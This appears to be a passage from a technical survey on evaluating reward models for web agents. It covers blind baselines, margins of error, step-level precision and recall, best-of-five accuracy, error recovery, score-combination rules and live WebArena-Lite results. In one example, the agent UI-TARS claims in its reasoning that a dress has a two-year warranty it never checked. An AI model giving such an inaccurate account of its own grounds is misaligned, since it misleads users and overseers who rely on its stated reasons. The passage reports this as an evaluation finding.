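One easy check is to train a second model that sees the two actions but not the instruction, the page or the agent's history. Since nobody can judge a click without knowing the task, any accuracy above 50% must come from cues in the actions themselves. If this model scores 75%, a full model's 85% is much less impressive, because the full model can use the same cues.

Part of the blind model's accuracy on WebPRMBench can be worked out from published counts. Actions that fill in a box make up 20.3% of the chosen actions and 8.3% of the rejected ones. Consider a rule that prefers such an action whenever only one of the two candidates is of this type, and otherwise guesses. Its accuracy is

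50% + (20.3% − 8.3%) ÷ 2 = 56%.

This cue alone is weak, but a trained blind model could also use the explanations, the wording of typed text and the other types of action, which could make it considerably more accurate. The training pairs probably contain stronger cues, since most of their wrong actions differ in type from the correct one or refer to an element that isn't on the page.

*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* reports a "no state" result in which the reward model still sees the current page and lacks only a prediction of the next one, so this result is not a blind baseline.

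Simple rules are another baseline. *IdeaReward* (2026), which trains reward models to compare ideas for research projects, tested a rule that prefers the longer description and another that prefers the one mentioning more datasets. On pairs labelled by reviews, the length rule was right 50.1% of the time and the dataset rule 51.0%, so neither cue would have helped a reward model. On pairs labelled by annotators, the dataset rule reached 63.0%, so a reward model's accuracy on those pairs is weaker evidence that it understands the ideas.

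The most direct way to test whether a reward model relies on authorship is to reverse the usual pattern. In most of *IdeaReward*'s human–model pairs, the human idea is better, so *IdeaReward* includes 60 pairs in which a language model's idea is better than a weak human one. A reward model that relied entirely on authorship would get nearly all of these wrong. Both trained reward models scored above 70% on them, so they cannot be relying on authorship alone, though they may still give it some weight. A similar test for web agents could pair a demonstrator's needless scroll with a useful click proposed by a model.

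Developers can also look for shortcuts during training. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) alters training examples without changing their meaning and measures how far the margin moves or whether the preference flips. Pairs sensitive to these changes then get less weight in the Bradley-Terry loss. For agents, the natural change would be to have one model rewrite the explanations of both actions in the same style. If accuracy fell sharply, much of it had depended on the original wording.

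### How uncertain the percentages are

Small test sets make many published differences hard to interpret. For an accuracy p measured on n independent states, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n).

WebPRMBench includes 30 states from AssistantBench. WebArbiter ranked the correct action first in 70% of them, with a margin of error of about 16 points either way. At the same accuracy, the margin would be about 6 points on the 201 WebArena states and 3 points on the 707 from Mind2Web. GPT-4o-mini scored 73.3% on the AssistantBench states, getting one more right than WebArbiter.

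The 30 states supply 120 pairs, but treating these pairs as independent would understate the uncertainty in pairwise accuracy. All four pairs from a state share the same correct action, so a model that misjudges that action tends to get several of them wrong. An accuracy of 88% has a margin of error of 6 points if the pairs are independent and 12 points if the model always gets a state's four pairs all right or all wrong, and the true margin lies between these figures.

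States from one task are not independent either. The 69 WebArena states in WebRewardBench seem to come from 20 tasks, because the share of tasks that a model gets right at every step is always a multiple of 5%. If results within a task have a correlation of 0.3, the margin of error is about a third wider than the formula gives. Researchers can account for this by resampling whole tasks instead of single pairs when they estimate the margin.

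The best way to compare two models tested on the same states is to count the states where only one of them is right. *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences* reports that a Qwen3-8B reward model ranked the correct action first in 60.0% of the AssistantBench states (18 of 30) after training on the WebArbiter data and in 73.3% (22 of 30) after training on SurfPRM-Data. Even if the model trained on SurfPRM-Data got the same 18 states right plus four more, chance alone would favour it on all four one time in sixteen. The averages over all four sources are better evidence, because training on SurfPRM-Data gave higher average accuracy with each of the six base models tested.

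### Accuracy on single labelled steps

In a paired test, every wrong action comes with a correct one, so guessing scores 50% no matter how rare mistakes are in practice. When each step has its own label, the score from guessing depends on what share of steps are wrong.

*SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test set called CUAStepBench, built from 278 attempts at tasks in 177 applications. People labelled every step the agents executed, and about 500 of the roughly 5,000 steps were errors. A model that called every step correct would therefore miss all the errors and still be about 90% accurate.

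Wan and colleagues use two other measures. Precision is the share of the steps the model flags as errors that really are errors. Recall is the share of all the errors that it flags. A model can raise its recall by flagging more steps, but it will usually lose precision. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

The paper's own judge, SeekJudge-9B, had a precision of 44.5%, a recall of 33.1% and an F1 of 38.0%. If 500 of 5,000 steps were errors, it would find about 166 of them, miss 334 and wrongly flag about 206 correct steps. Its accuracy would be 89.2%, slightly below the 90% achieved by calling every step correct. An earlier judge, CUAJudge, running on a model with 8 billion weights, had a higher precision of 66.7% but a recall of only 12.6%. Its accuracy would be 90.6%, although it would find only about 63 of the 500 errors.

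Wan and colleagues deliberately made the test hard by keeping the attempts whose outcome their own system, running on stronger models, could not confidently determine. SeekJudge-9B would probably find a larger share of the errors in ordinary attempts.

Wan and colleagues also checked whether using the test data for fitting had inflated their results for whole attempts. SeekJudge-9B rates each attempt on seven scales, and a small statistical model turns the ratings into a verdict. They had fitted this second model on the same three test sets they used for evaluation. When they refitted it and tested it only on attempts left out of the fitting, F1 fell by less than one point on two test sets and rose by 1.6 points on CUAStepBench. Fitting it on a different test set, AgentRewardBench, lowered F1 on CUAStepBench from 74.2% to 70.1%. A model with seven inputs can memorise very little, so this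 result doesn't show whether reward models with billions of weights memorise their training data.

*CUARewardBench* is more evenly balanced, with 182 good and 164 bad actions, so calling every action good would be right 52.6% of the time. It treats "good" as the positive label, so precision is the share of actions called good that are actually good, and recall is the share of good actions that the model calls good. Negative predictive value is the share of actions called bad that are actually bad, and specificity is the share of bad actions that the model calls bad.

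The best single judge was GLM-4.5V, an openly available vision-language model. The first two rows below show its results with two different prompts, in per cent:

| Judge | Precision | Negative predictive value | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V, shown the attempt up to the current step | 64.0 | 78.5 | 89.0 | 44.5 | 67.9 |
| GLM-4.5V, shown the whole attempt | 69.5 | 64.2 | 66.1 | 67.7 | 66.9 |
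| Three judgements that must all agree | 81.7 | 85.1 | 48.9 | 24.4 | 37.3 |

The two prompts give almost the same accuracy but lead to different mistakes. With the first, GLM-4.5V saw only the attempt so far and accepted more than half of the bad actions. With the second, it could also see what happened next, and it caught about two thirds of the bad actions but rejected a third of the good ones. The second prompt also asks for a stricter analysis, so the later steps may not account for the whole difference. A reward model that has to choose an action before the agent executes it sees only the attempt so far, as with the first prompt.

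The last row combines GLM-4.5V under both prompts with Qwen2.5-VL-32B under the second, and gives a verdict only when all three judgements agree. Its accuracy is only 37.3% because every missing verdict counts as wrong. The percentages imply that the method judged about 156 of the 346 actions and was right on 129 of them, or 83%. *CUARewardBench* argues that this trade-off of fewer verdicts for higher accuracy is good for training, since developers can collect more attempts to make up for the unjudged actions. But the method gave no verdict on about 104 of the 164 bad actions, and these may be the deceptive ones that an agent most needs to learn to avoid.

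## From correct single actions to a finished task

Pairwise accuracy measures how often a reward model picks the better of two actions. An agent working on a real task usually has more than two candidate actions at each step, and it has to choose well over many steps. Both make a flawless attempt less likely, though an agent can make some mistakes and still complete the task.

### From one rival action to four

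If a reward model ranks each pair correctly with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it ranks the right action above all four wrong ones with probability p⁴. On Zhang and colleagues' test set, GPT-4o-mini had an average pairwise accuracy of 82.6%, which would give a best-of-five accuracy of 0.826⁴, or 47%, if its mistakes were independent. Its measured best-of-five accuracy was 56.9%. The 7-billion-parameter WebArbiter had a pairwise accuracy of 89.2%, which would give 63%, and its measured best-of-five accuracy was 74.6%.

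Both models did better than the formula predicts because their mistakes cluster. A model that misjudges the correct action tends to get several of that state's four comparisons wrong. Suppose a model misranks 43 of the 400 pairs from 100 states, which is close to WebArbiter's error rate. If every mistake falls in a different state, the model fails in 43 states and best-of-five accuracy is 57%. If the mistakes fall in as few states as possible, it fails in only 11 and accuracy is 89%. WebArbiter failed in about 25 of every 100 states, with an average of 1.7 mistakes in each.

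The amount of clustering varies with the source of the states (all figures in per cent):

| Source | WebArbiter's pairwise accuracy | Best-of-five if independent | Best-of-five measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web | 97.1 | 88.8 | 89.5 |
| WebArena | 88.4 | 61.2 | 68.7 |
| AssistantBench | 89.2 | 63.2 | 70.0 |
| WorkArena | 82.1 | 45.4 | 70.2 |

On WorkArena, a set of office software tasks, WebArbiter got an average of 2.4 of the four comparisons wrong in each state where it failed. It seems to have either interpreted a page well enough to reject every wrong action or badly misjudged the correct one.

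Two models with similar pairwise accuracy can differ a lot when they choose among five actions. GPT-5 scored 82.1% on pairs, half a point below GPT-4o-mini. But its best-of-five accuracy was 65.5%, 8.6 points higher than GPT-4o-mini's, because its mistakes fell in fewer states.

Across all the models they tested, Zhang and colleagues found that pairwise accuracy and best-of-five accuracy had correlations of 0.94 on Mind2Web, 0.96 on WebArena and 0.84 on both AssistantBench and WorkArena. We would expect high correlations because both measures come from the same comparisons. Best-of-five accuracy separates the models more clearly. On WebArena, for example, the models' scores had a standard deviation of 15 points for best-of-five accuracy and 8 for pairwise accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also argue that best-of-five accuracy corresponds better to how well an agent performs, but these correlations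 can't support that because neither score measures whether an agent finished a task.

### From one step to a whole route

If WebArbiter picked the correct action 74.6% of the time at each step, and its mistakes at different steps were independent, it would pick correctly at all ten steps of a task about 5% of the time (0.746¹⁰). The easy, medium and hard tasks that Kim and colleagues collected have median lengths of 5, 9 and 20 steps, for which the figures would be 23%, 7% and 0.3%. To have a 50% chance of picking correctly at all ten steps, WebArbiter would need 93.3% accuracy at each step.

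Kim and colleagues measured this directly with trajectory accuracy, the share of tasks in which the reward model ranks the correct action first at every step. Their test set has 776 steps from 220 tasks, or about 3.5 steps per task. The next table compares the results for the larger Web-Shepherd, using reference checklists, with what independent mistakes over 3.5 steps would give (in per cent):

| Test states | Correct action ranked first | Whole task if independent | Trajectory accuracy measured |
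|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web, new tasks | 82.4 | 51 | 57.5 |
| Mind2Web, new websites | 80.4 | 47 | 51.3 |
| Mind2Web, new domains | 85.9 | 59 | 61.2 |
| WebArena | 95.7 | 86 | 85.0 |

The predictions are fairly close, so mistakes at different steps of a task depend on each other less than mistakes within one state do. Part of the remaining difference probably comes from averaging over tasks of different lengths, because short tasks raise the average by more than long ones lower it.

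The same arithmetic explains why weaker judges score so low on this measure. GPT-4o ranked the correct action first in 53.6% of the WebArena states but did so at every step in only 15% of the tasks. On a ten-step task, Web-Shepherd's 85.9% accuracy per step would give it about a 22% chance of ranking the correct action first every time.

### Mistakes an agent can repair

Trajectory accuracy measures how often a reward model would follow the expert's route exactly. It is a poor estimate of how often an agent will finish the task, and agents guided by WebArbiter finish far more than 5% of their tasks.

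One reason is that several actions may work at a given step. If three in ten of the actions WebArbiter wrongly prefers would also have worked, the chance of an acceptable action at each step would rise from 74.6% to 82.2%, and the chance of ten in a row from 5% to 14%.

The more important reason is that an agent can recover from many mistakes. Trajectory accuracy cannot measure recovery, because every test state lies on the expert's route. If the reward model picks a wrong action at the second step, the test still continues from the page the expert reached, so it never includes the page that the wrong action would have led to.

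Whether a mistake can be repaired often depends on what the agent does next. In a case study by Zhang and colleagues, the agent has to find a particular merge request (a proposed change to a project's code) on GitLab, then thank the author for replying or send a reminder if there is no reply. The page lists several merge requests, and none is clearly the right one. Web-Shepherd preferred opening one at random, because this seemed to complete an item on its checklist, while WebArbiter preferred to search. An agent that opens the wrong merge request wastes two clicks if it notices and goes back, but if it doesn't notice, it posts a message to the wrong person.

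A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose a task has ten steps and the reward model picks the right action with probability 0.746 at each. At eight of the steps, such as opening menus and following links, the agent notices and undoes nine mistakes out of ten. At the other two, such as submitting a form, any mistake makes the task fail. A repairable step then turns out well with probability

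0.746 + 0.254 × 0.9 = 0.975,

and the task succeeds with probability

0.975⁸ × 0.746² = 0.45.

So the agent finishes 45% of its tasks even though it completes only 5% without a slip. Now suppose a developer can raise the reward model's accuracy to 95% at one kind of step but not the other:

| Accuracy at the eight repairable steps | Accuracy at the two irreversible steps | Average accuracy | Tasks finished |
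|---|---|---|---|
| 74.6% | 74.6% | 74.6% | 45% |
| 95% | 74.6% | 90.9% | 53% |
| 74.6% | 95% | 78.7% | 73% |

The reward model in the last row is 12 points less accurate on average than the one above it, but its agent finishes many more tasks. A test set that weights every step equally would rank these two models in the wrong order.

The example's treatment of repairs is optimistic. The agent would make about two mistakes across the eight repairable steps, and each would take at least two actions, the wrong one and another to undo it, so an agent with a tight step limit might reach it before finishing the task.

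It also assumes that one mistake doesn't make the next more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes how models tend to make more errors when their context contains their own earlier errors, which it calls self-conditioning. A manual review of failed attempts found signs of something similar in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These are rough estimates because, as the paper acknowledges, whether a single step in such tasks is correct is often a matter of opinion.

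Repairs make long tasks easier than the independent-error model predicts, and self-conditioning makes them harder. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, treats independent errors as a useful starting assumption that experiments have not confirmed. It instead describes a pattern in which attempts either go well or derail completely, and researchers can't yet reliably predict which will happen.

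### Correct steps in failed attempts

To study how correct steps relate to task success, researchers need attempts with labels for every step and for the outcome. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides 1,000 such attempts. Five models, ranging from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 to GPT-5, each attempted the same 200 tasks, 50 from each of four benchmarks: HotpotQA (questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles), GAIA, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard or BFCL (tool use over several turns) and τ²-Bench (customer-service conversations). People then labelled all 8,509 steps, where a step is one message from the agent, including any tool call.

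Each step received one of three labels:

- +1 if it was correct and moved the task forward
- 0 if it was reasonable but had little effect, such as opening a valid web address that returned an error
- −1 if it was incorrect or harmful, such as misreading a result, breaking a policy or repeating a failed action unchanged

After an agent made an error, every later step that depended on it also received −1, until the agent corrected the error or moved on to an unrelated part of the task. In the New York forum task, an agent that chose the wrong forum would get −1 for opening the form, typing the question and submitting it, even if it did each step competently.

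Two annotators labelled each attempt independently and agreed on 89.1% of steps. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.767. The annotators could consult labels from three language models, which might have made their answers more alike. However, the final labels matched the models' labels on only 67% to 72% of steps, and a separate group that labelled 100 attempts without the models' labels agreed with the original labels on 84.1% of steps.

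Both successful and failed attempts turned out to be mixtures:

| | HotpotQA | GAIA | BFCL | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct steps in failed attempts | 25.5% | 27.1% | 64.3% | 47.3% |
| Incorrect steps in successful attempts | 14.0% | 12.4% | 3.8% | 8.0% |
| Average steps in failed attempts | 5.2 | 7.8 | 9.6 | 15.8 |
| Average steps in successful attempts | 2.7 | 4.0 | 11.5 | 12.6 |

About 8% of the steps in successful customer-service conversations were incorrect, which is roughly one step in a conversation of about 13. In BFCL, almost two thirds of the steps in failed attempts were correct. A reward model could therefore score most steps in a failed attempt as correct and be right each time.

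Fan and colleagues conclude that failures result from an accumulation of local mistakes rather than a single wrong action. The share of incorrect steps is weak evidence for this because, under the rule about dependent steps, one early error can turn every later label into −1. An attempt with 60% incorrect steps may therefore contain only one original mistake.

The rule also affects comparisons between agents. The smallest Qwen3 model had the lowest success rate of the five but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to give up early on hard tasks. For example, an agent that takes two correct steps, makes an error and stops has 67% correct steps. An agent that takes four correct steps, makes an error and continues for five more steps that depend on the error has 40%, although it got further. A developer who compared these two agents by their share of correct steps would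 choose the one that gave up earlier.

Fan and colleagues then asked 20 language models to label the same attempts. The best, a version of Gemini 3 Flash that reasons before answering, matched 81.6% of the human step labels. But it agreed with people about where the first error occurred, or that there was none, in only 65.8% of attempts. Finding the first error matters most for repairs. In the longest quarter of attempts, the models' accuracy on single steps fell by 4 to 13 points, and their accuracy in finding the first error fell by 11 to 22. The models also labeled too many steps correct and had particular trouble with neutral steps, whose value often becomes clear only later.

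Models that labelled steps more accurately were also better at judging whether an attempt had succeeded, with a correlation of 0.81. This gives some support to using step accuracy to choose a judge, but most of the correlation could arise because large models are generally more capable than small ones.

### Where similar agents go wrong

Agents with the same success rate can need help with different steps. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) introduces WebStep, a benchmark for studying this, with 1,800 tasks on ten artificial websites. Its software records each meaningful change, such as a search or the opening of a product page, without human labelling. Every task has exactly one right item, and many have decoys that look the same as it in a list of results and differ only on their own pages.

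Chung and colleagues separate finding the item from acting on it. Exploration succeeds if the last item the agent opened before its first attempt at the final action was the right one. Execution is the success rate among the attempts that passed this test. The first version of the paper gives these results:

| Agent | Tasks finished | Exploration | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 31.4% | 43.6% | 55.7% |
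| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 31.9% | 43.6% | 55.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 32.6% | 46.3% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 57.9% | 66.1% | 73.7% |
| OpenAI's browser agent (GPT-5.4) | 82.2% | 87.7% | 86.2% |

A revised version, which adds an agent built on Claude, reports 34% to 37% for the three small agents. UI-TARS found the right item slightly more often than the other two small agents but was worse at completing the task after finding it. Fara and GUI-Owl have the same figures in this table but failed in different ways. When GUI-Owl kept going past the point where it should have finished, 65% of its extra actions were filter changes. Fara tended to attempt the final action too early.

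Agents can also finish a task without following a sensible process. Fara passed both tests in 24% of tasks (0.436 × 0.557) but finished 31%, so about a quarter of its successes came without passing the exploration test. In one email task, for example, the agent has to find which of several similar emails from Priya Patel contains a certain keyword, and star it. The reference route opens the emails one by one and takes seven actions. UI-TARS succeeded by searching for the keyword and starring the result without opening it. A reward model that had learned to require checking each email would have scored this attempt too low.

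Skipping the check can also ruin an attempt. Asked to put a dress with a two-year warranty in the shopping cart, UI-TARS opened a dress from the results, immediately added it to the cart and stopped. It wrote in its reasoning that the dress had a two-year warranty, though it had never looked at the warranty information on the page. A reward model that relied on the agent's stated reason would probably have approved the action. In another case, Fara reached the right code repository but clicked beside its star button, an error that a second click could have fixed.

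Chung and colleagues compared successful and failed attempts at the same task and located the last state they shared, in order to find the decisive mistakes. When the agent took a wrong action there, it most often opened the wrong item. When it finished too early, it had usually skipped looking at an item's page. A reward model would help these agents most if it were accurate when the agent chooses which item to open and when it decides that it has seen enough.

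WebStep also gives some evidence that success falls more slowly with task length than it would if errors at each step were independent. In the revised version, Fara found the right item in 42.6% of tasks whose shortest route has one step and in 40.8% of those whose shortest route has ten. If it had an independent 42.6% chance of success at every step, it would complete almost no ten-step tasks. The agent built on Claude fell from 96.3% to 85.9%, whereas independent errors would give 69%. Qwen3.5 fell further, from 72.2% to 45.1%, but still much less than it would with independent errors.

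The number of decoys had a clearer effect than the number of steps. Fara's rate fell from 64.1% with one decoy to 32.8% with three. Long and short tasks on these sites also differ in kind, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. But the results suggest that a few hard decisions cause more failures than many easy ones.

### Combining step scores

*Rewarding the Scientific Process* describes the sum and the mean of the step scores as the usual ways to rank finished attempts. A developer can also rank them by their lowest or last step score, and *SCAN* (2025) tests both alternatives on mathematical reasoning.

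These rules can disagree completely. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at the New York forum task:

- Attempt A takes the direct route and posts correctly, with scores of 0.75, 0.80, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.80.
- Attempt B chooses the wrong forum at the second step and posts there, with scores of 0.95, 0.30, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.90.
- Attempt C chooses the wrong forum, goes back and then posts correctly, with scores of 0.70, 0.30, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.98.
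- Attempt D wanders between forums for twelve steps, each scored 0.50, and stops without posting.

| Attempt | Outcome | Sum | Mean | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Success | 3.90 | 0.78 | **0.75** | 0.80 |
| B | Failure | 4.05 | **0.81** | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| C | Success | 5.13 | 0.73 | 0.30 | **0.98** |
| D | Failure | **6.00** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

D has the highest sum because it has the most steps. Wan and colleagues average their step scores so that a longer attempt gets no extra reward in training. But B has the highest mean, because its four high-scoring steps outweigh one fatal error. A has the highest minimum, but C and B have the same minimum even though the agent repaired its mistake in C. C has the highest last-step score. However, using only that score ignores everything earlier, so B would rank first if the reward model scored pressing "submit" very highly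 without accounting for which forum the agent was in.

The choice of rule matters in mathematics too. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found that the maximum did badly, as one would expect, since one good step can't make up for errors elsewhere. The mean did slightly better than the minimum, but the paper adopted the minimum because a single error invalidates a proof. *Grounding the Score* (2026), on reasoning about images, prefers the geometric mean, which multiplies n scores and takes the nth root. This penalises a very low score more than the ordinary mean does, without favouring short attempts as a plain product would. In the forum example, it chooses A, at 0.78, over B, at 0.75. The paper's proposed method also improved selection under most of the other rules.

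The argument from proofs is weaker for agents because they can go back and correct a mistake. If a successful customer-service conversation contains about one incorrect step on average, ranking conversations by their worst step will place many successes as low as failures.

The best rule also depends on what the scores measure. Web-Shepherd's checklist score starts low in every attempt, so the minimum will usually come from an early step and be of little use for detecting mistakes. The last score is more useful because it shows how far the agent got. In 30 successful and 30 failed attempts that Kim and colleagues plotted, the score rose steadily in the successes and stayed fairly flat in the failures. If each score instead estimates whether a single step is correct, the last score covers only the final action, so the minimum or geometric mean makes more sense. None of these rules is reliable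 for scores learned from pairs of actions in the same state, because training doesn't determine the level of the scores in each state.

Fan and colleagues tested some simple rules on agents, using eight attempts at each GAIA question. Their percentages are all multiples of 1/53, so the test probably had 53 questions, and one question is worth 1.9 points. A judge labelled the steps and the outcome of each attempt, and four rules used these labels to choose an attempt. The first took the first attempt that the judge considered successful. The next two took the attempt with the most positive steps or with the highest share of them. The last, a combined rule, kept the attempts judged successful and then chose among them by their step labels. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly:

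| Judge | Most positive steps | Highest share of positive steps | Outcome only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 41.5 | 47.2 | 37.7 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 45.3 | 49.1 | 35.9 | 50.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.7 | 45.3 | 47.2 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning version | 50.9 | 54.7 | 56.6 | 64.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.1 | 54.7 | 56.6 | 58.5 |

The share of positive steps worked better than the number of positive steps with all five judges, which fits the objection to sums. The two judges that were weakest on outcomes did better with steps alone than with outcomes alone, and the other three did the reverse. Adding step labels to the outcome helped every judge, though two of them gained only one question.

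Taking the most common answer among the eight attempts, without a judge, gave 49.1%, which matched or beat the combined rule for two of the five judges. This method works only when attempts end in short answers that can be compared, so it can't be used for tasks such as posting on a forum. At least one of the eight attempts was right for 77.4% of the questions, so even the best combination missed seven questions that a perfect judge would have got right.

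Fan and colleagues also tested the combined rule without marking down the steps that followed from an error. The result fell from 64.2% to 50.9% for the reasoning version of DeepSeek and from 58.5% to 52.8% for Gemini, but rose from 49.1% to 52.8% for the ordinary version of DeepSeek. They argue that the rule helps only if the judge can reliably trace which steps depend on an error. A judge that wrongly flags an early step may then mark down all the sound steps that follow it.

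## Using scores to choose actions during a task

In best-of-n selection, the agent executes whichever of the policy's proposed actions the reward model ranks highest. The policy then proposes its next actions from the resulting page, so each choice affects later candidates, an effect that tests on stored pairs can't measure.

Kim and colleagues sample 20 replies from the policy, with enough randomness that they vary, and keep the five most frequent actions as candidates. Web-Shepherd scores each candidate, and if two actions tie, the agent takes the one the policy proposed more often.

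They tested this on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 WebArena tasks with corrected checking programs. The percentages they report are consistent with 46 tasks on a shopping site, 35 in a shop's administration pages, 21 on a forum, 32 on GitLab and 31 on a map site.

### Web-Shepherd on 165 tasks

The table gives the number of tasks finished with each policy:

| Reward model | GPT-4o-mini as policy | GPT-4o as policy |
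|---|---|---|
| None | 39 (23.6%) | 52 (31.5%) |
| GPT-4o-mini, no checklist | 26 (15.8%) | not reported |
| GPT-4o-mini, with checklist | 40 (24.2%) | 44 (26.7%) |
| Web-Shepherd-3B | 53 (32.1%) | 61 (37.0%) |
| Web-Shepherd-8B | 57 (34.5%) | 65 (39.4%) |

These tests date from 2025 and used OpenAI models from 2024, so the success rates don't show what agents achieve in December 2026. The differences between rows are more informative. GPT-4o-mini finished 13 fewer tasks when it rated its own candidate actions without a checklist than when it acted without ratings. When it used a checklist to rate them, it did about as well as it did without ratings. When the larger Web-Shepherd rated the candidates instead, GPT-4o-mini finished 18 more tasks than it did without ratings, and five more than the stronger GPT-4o finished alone.

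If the two runs are treated as separate samples, the gain of 18 tasks is 10.9 percentage points with a margin of error of 9.7, so it is probably real but its size is uncertain. Comparing the runs task by task would be more precise. It would also show whether the agent gained 18 tasks and lost none or, for example, gained 30 and lost 12, which would matter to a user who relied on one of the lost tasks. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) compares its results on the same 165 tasks this way to count gains and regressions separately.

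The experiment also lacks a control in which the agent samples 20 replies and executes the most frequent action, without a reward model. If that would beat a single reply, part of Web-Shepherd's gain comes from the extra sampling. Comparisons between reward models don't have this problem, because all the models chose from candidates sampled in the same way.

With GPT-4o as the policy, Web-Shepherd helped on every site except GitLab. GPT-4o finished 18 of the 32 GitLab tasks alone, 17 with the smaller Web-Shepherd, 15 with the larger one and 13 with GPT-4o-mini as judge. A loss of three tasks out of 32 could easily be chance, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that checklists may have contributed, because they tend to favour one route to a function and GitLab often has several. GPT-4o also did better on GitLab than on any other site, so a reward model that overruled its usual choice was more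 likely to do harm there. As the policy, GPT-4o-mini finished only 11 GitLab tasks alone and 13 with Web-Shepherd.

The variety of rejected actions in training mattered too. When Kim and colleagues trained Web-Shepherd with one rejected action for each chosen one, the GPT-4o-mini agent finished 41 tasks. With four rejected actions for each chosen one, it finished 53. (They label this model as the 8-billion-parameter version, but its results on every site are identical to those of the 3-billion-parameter version in the main experiment.)

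They also tried using Web-Shepherd's written feedback to revise actions. Whenever an action scored lower than the one at the previous step, GPT-4o-mini received this feedback and proposed a new action, up to twice. This raised the number of finished tasks from 39 to 44 with the smaller Web-Shepherd and 46 with the larger. Choosing among five candidates worked better, perhaps because revision starts only after a drop in the score and produces at most three candidates.

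### WebArbiter on nearly the same tasks

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with WebArbiter, which picks one of five candidates through a knockout tournament. They report success rates of 40.5% with GPT-4o-mini as the policy and 47.0% with GPT-4o.

Zhang and colleagues report a success rate of 23.48% for the unaided GPT-4o-mini agent, while the original paper by Kim and colleagues reports 23.64% for the same run. The figures differ because Kim and colleagues divided 39 successes by 165 tasks, whereas Zhang and colleagues averaged the success rates of the five sites, which gives the 21 forum tasks as much weight as the 46 shopping tasks. Averaging by site also lowers the success rate with the larger Web-Shepherd from 34.55% to 34.34%.

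More importantly, they copied the unaided and Web-Shepherd results from the earlier paper and ran tests only for the other rows. Their own percentages fit 155 tasks, not 165, so ten tasks seem to be missing. If so, WebArbiter finished 63 of 155 tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the policy. Even if it had failed all ten missing tasks, its total would be 63 of 165, six more than Web-Shepherd's.

WebArbiter's six-task advantage over Web-Shepherd is uncertain because it is well within sampling error and the two teams may have used different prompts or versions of the policy. Its advantage over using no reward model (63 tasks against 39) is much better supported.

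The gain varied by site. On map tasks, WebArbiter doubled the success rate of both policies from 19% to 38%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its ability to judge whether a search query names the right place. On the shop's administration pages, WebArbiter did no better than Web-Shepherd with either policy. On GitLab, GPT-4o succeeded on 56.7% of tasks with WebArbiter and 56.3% unaided, and none of the reward models clearly improved its results.

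### Better on pairs but less useful in live tasks

The results on stored WebArena pairs and in live tasks put the reward models in different orders. The live results are averages over sites, and all figures are in per cent:

| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-five accuracy | Live success, GPT-4o-mini as policy | Live success, GPT-4o as policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 23.5 | 31.9 |
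| Web-Shepherd-8B | 68.3 | 43.9 | 34.3 | 40.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.2 | 56.7 | 24.5 | 33.0 |
| WebArbiter-7B | 88.4 | 68.7 | 40.5 | 47.0 |

WebArbiter is best on every measure, but a developer who chose between GPT-4o-mini and Web-Shepherd by either accuracy measure would choose the less useful one. GPT-4o-mini is more accurate than Web-Shepherd by ten points on pairs and almost 13 on best-of-five. However, it raises live success by only about one point with either policy, while Web-Shepherd raises it by nine to eleven.

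Sampling error is unlikely to explain this. On the 201 WebArena states, the ten-point gap in pairwise accuracy exceeds its margin of error of about four to nine points, depending on how much the mistakes cluster. In Kim and colleagues' live runs, Web-Shepherd beat GPT-4o-mini by 17 tasks with one policy and 21 with the other. Both gaps slightly exceed their margins of error of about ten points.

GPT-4o-mini judged actions differently in the two tests, which probably explains part of the reversal. On the stored pairs it compared two actions side by side, but in Kim and colleagues' live test it assessed each candidate alone, which it does badly. On their own stored WebArena states, it ranked the correct action first among five only 39.1% of the time with a reference checklist and far less often without one, so its judgements could well make an agent worse.

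But Zhang and colleagues also ran GPT-4o-mini as a live judge, and the live success rate of 24.5% in the table comes from that run. They presumably used the same side-by-side comparisons as for the stored pairs. If so, the format can't be the whole explanation. This estimate of the gain is weak, however, because the unaided baseline comes from the other paper. If the unaided agent would have done worse in Zhang and colleagues' set-up, both GPT-4o-mini and WebArbiter helped more than the table shows.

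Checklists help GPT-4o-mini, but Web-Shepherd was more useful because it is better at judging actions against a checklist. Given the same reference checklists, it ranked the correct action first far more often than GPT-4o-mini did. The quality of the checklists each model writes doesn't explain the difference. On a scale of 1 to 5, GPT-4o gave the larger Web-Shepherd's checklists an average of 3.91 and GPT-4o-mini's 4.14.

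The wrong actions in the stored test also came from ten models, whereas all five candidates in a live task come from one policy. When GPT-4o-mini judges its own proposals, it may approve an action based on the same misreading that produced it. The results with GPT-4o as policy suggest this is not the main cause, because GPT-4o-mini was no more useful for judging GPT-4o's proposals. However, the two models come from the same developer and may make some of the same mistakes.

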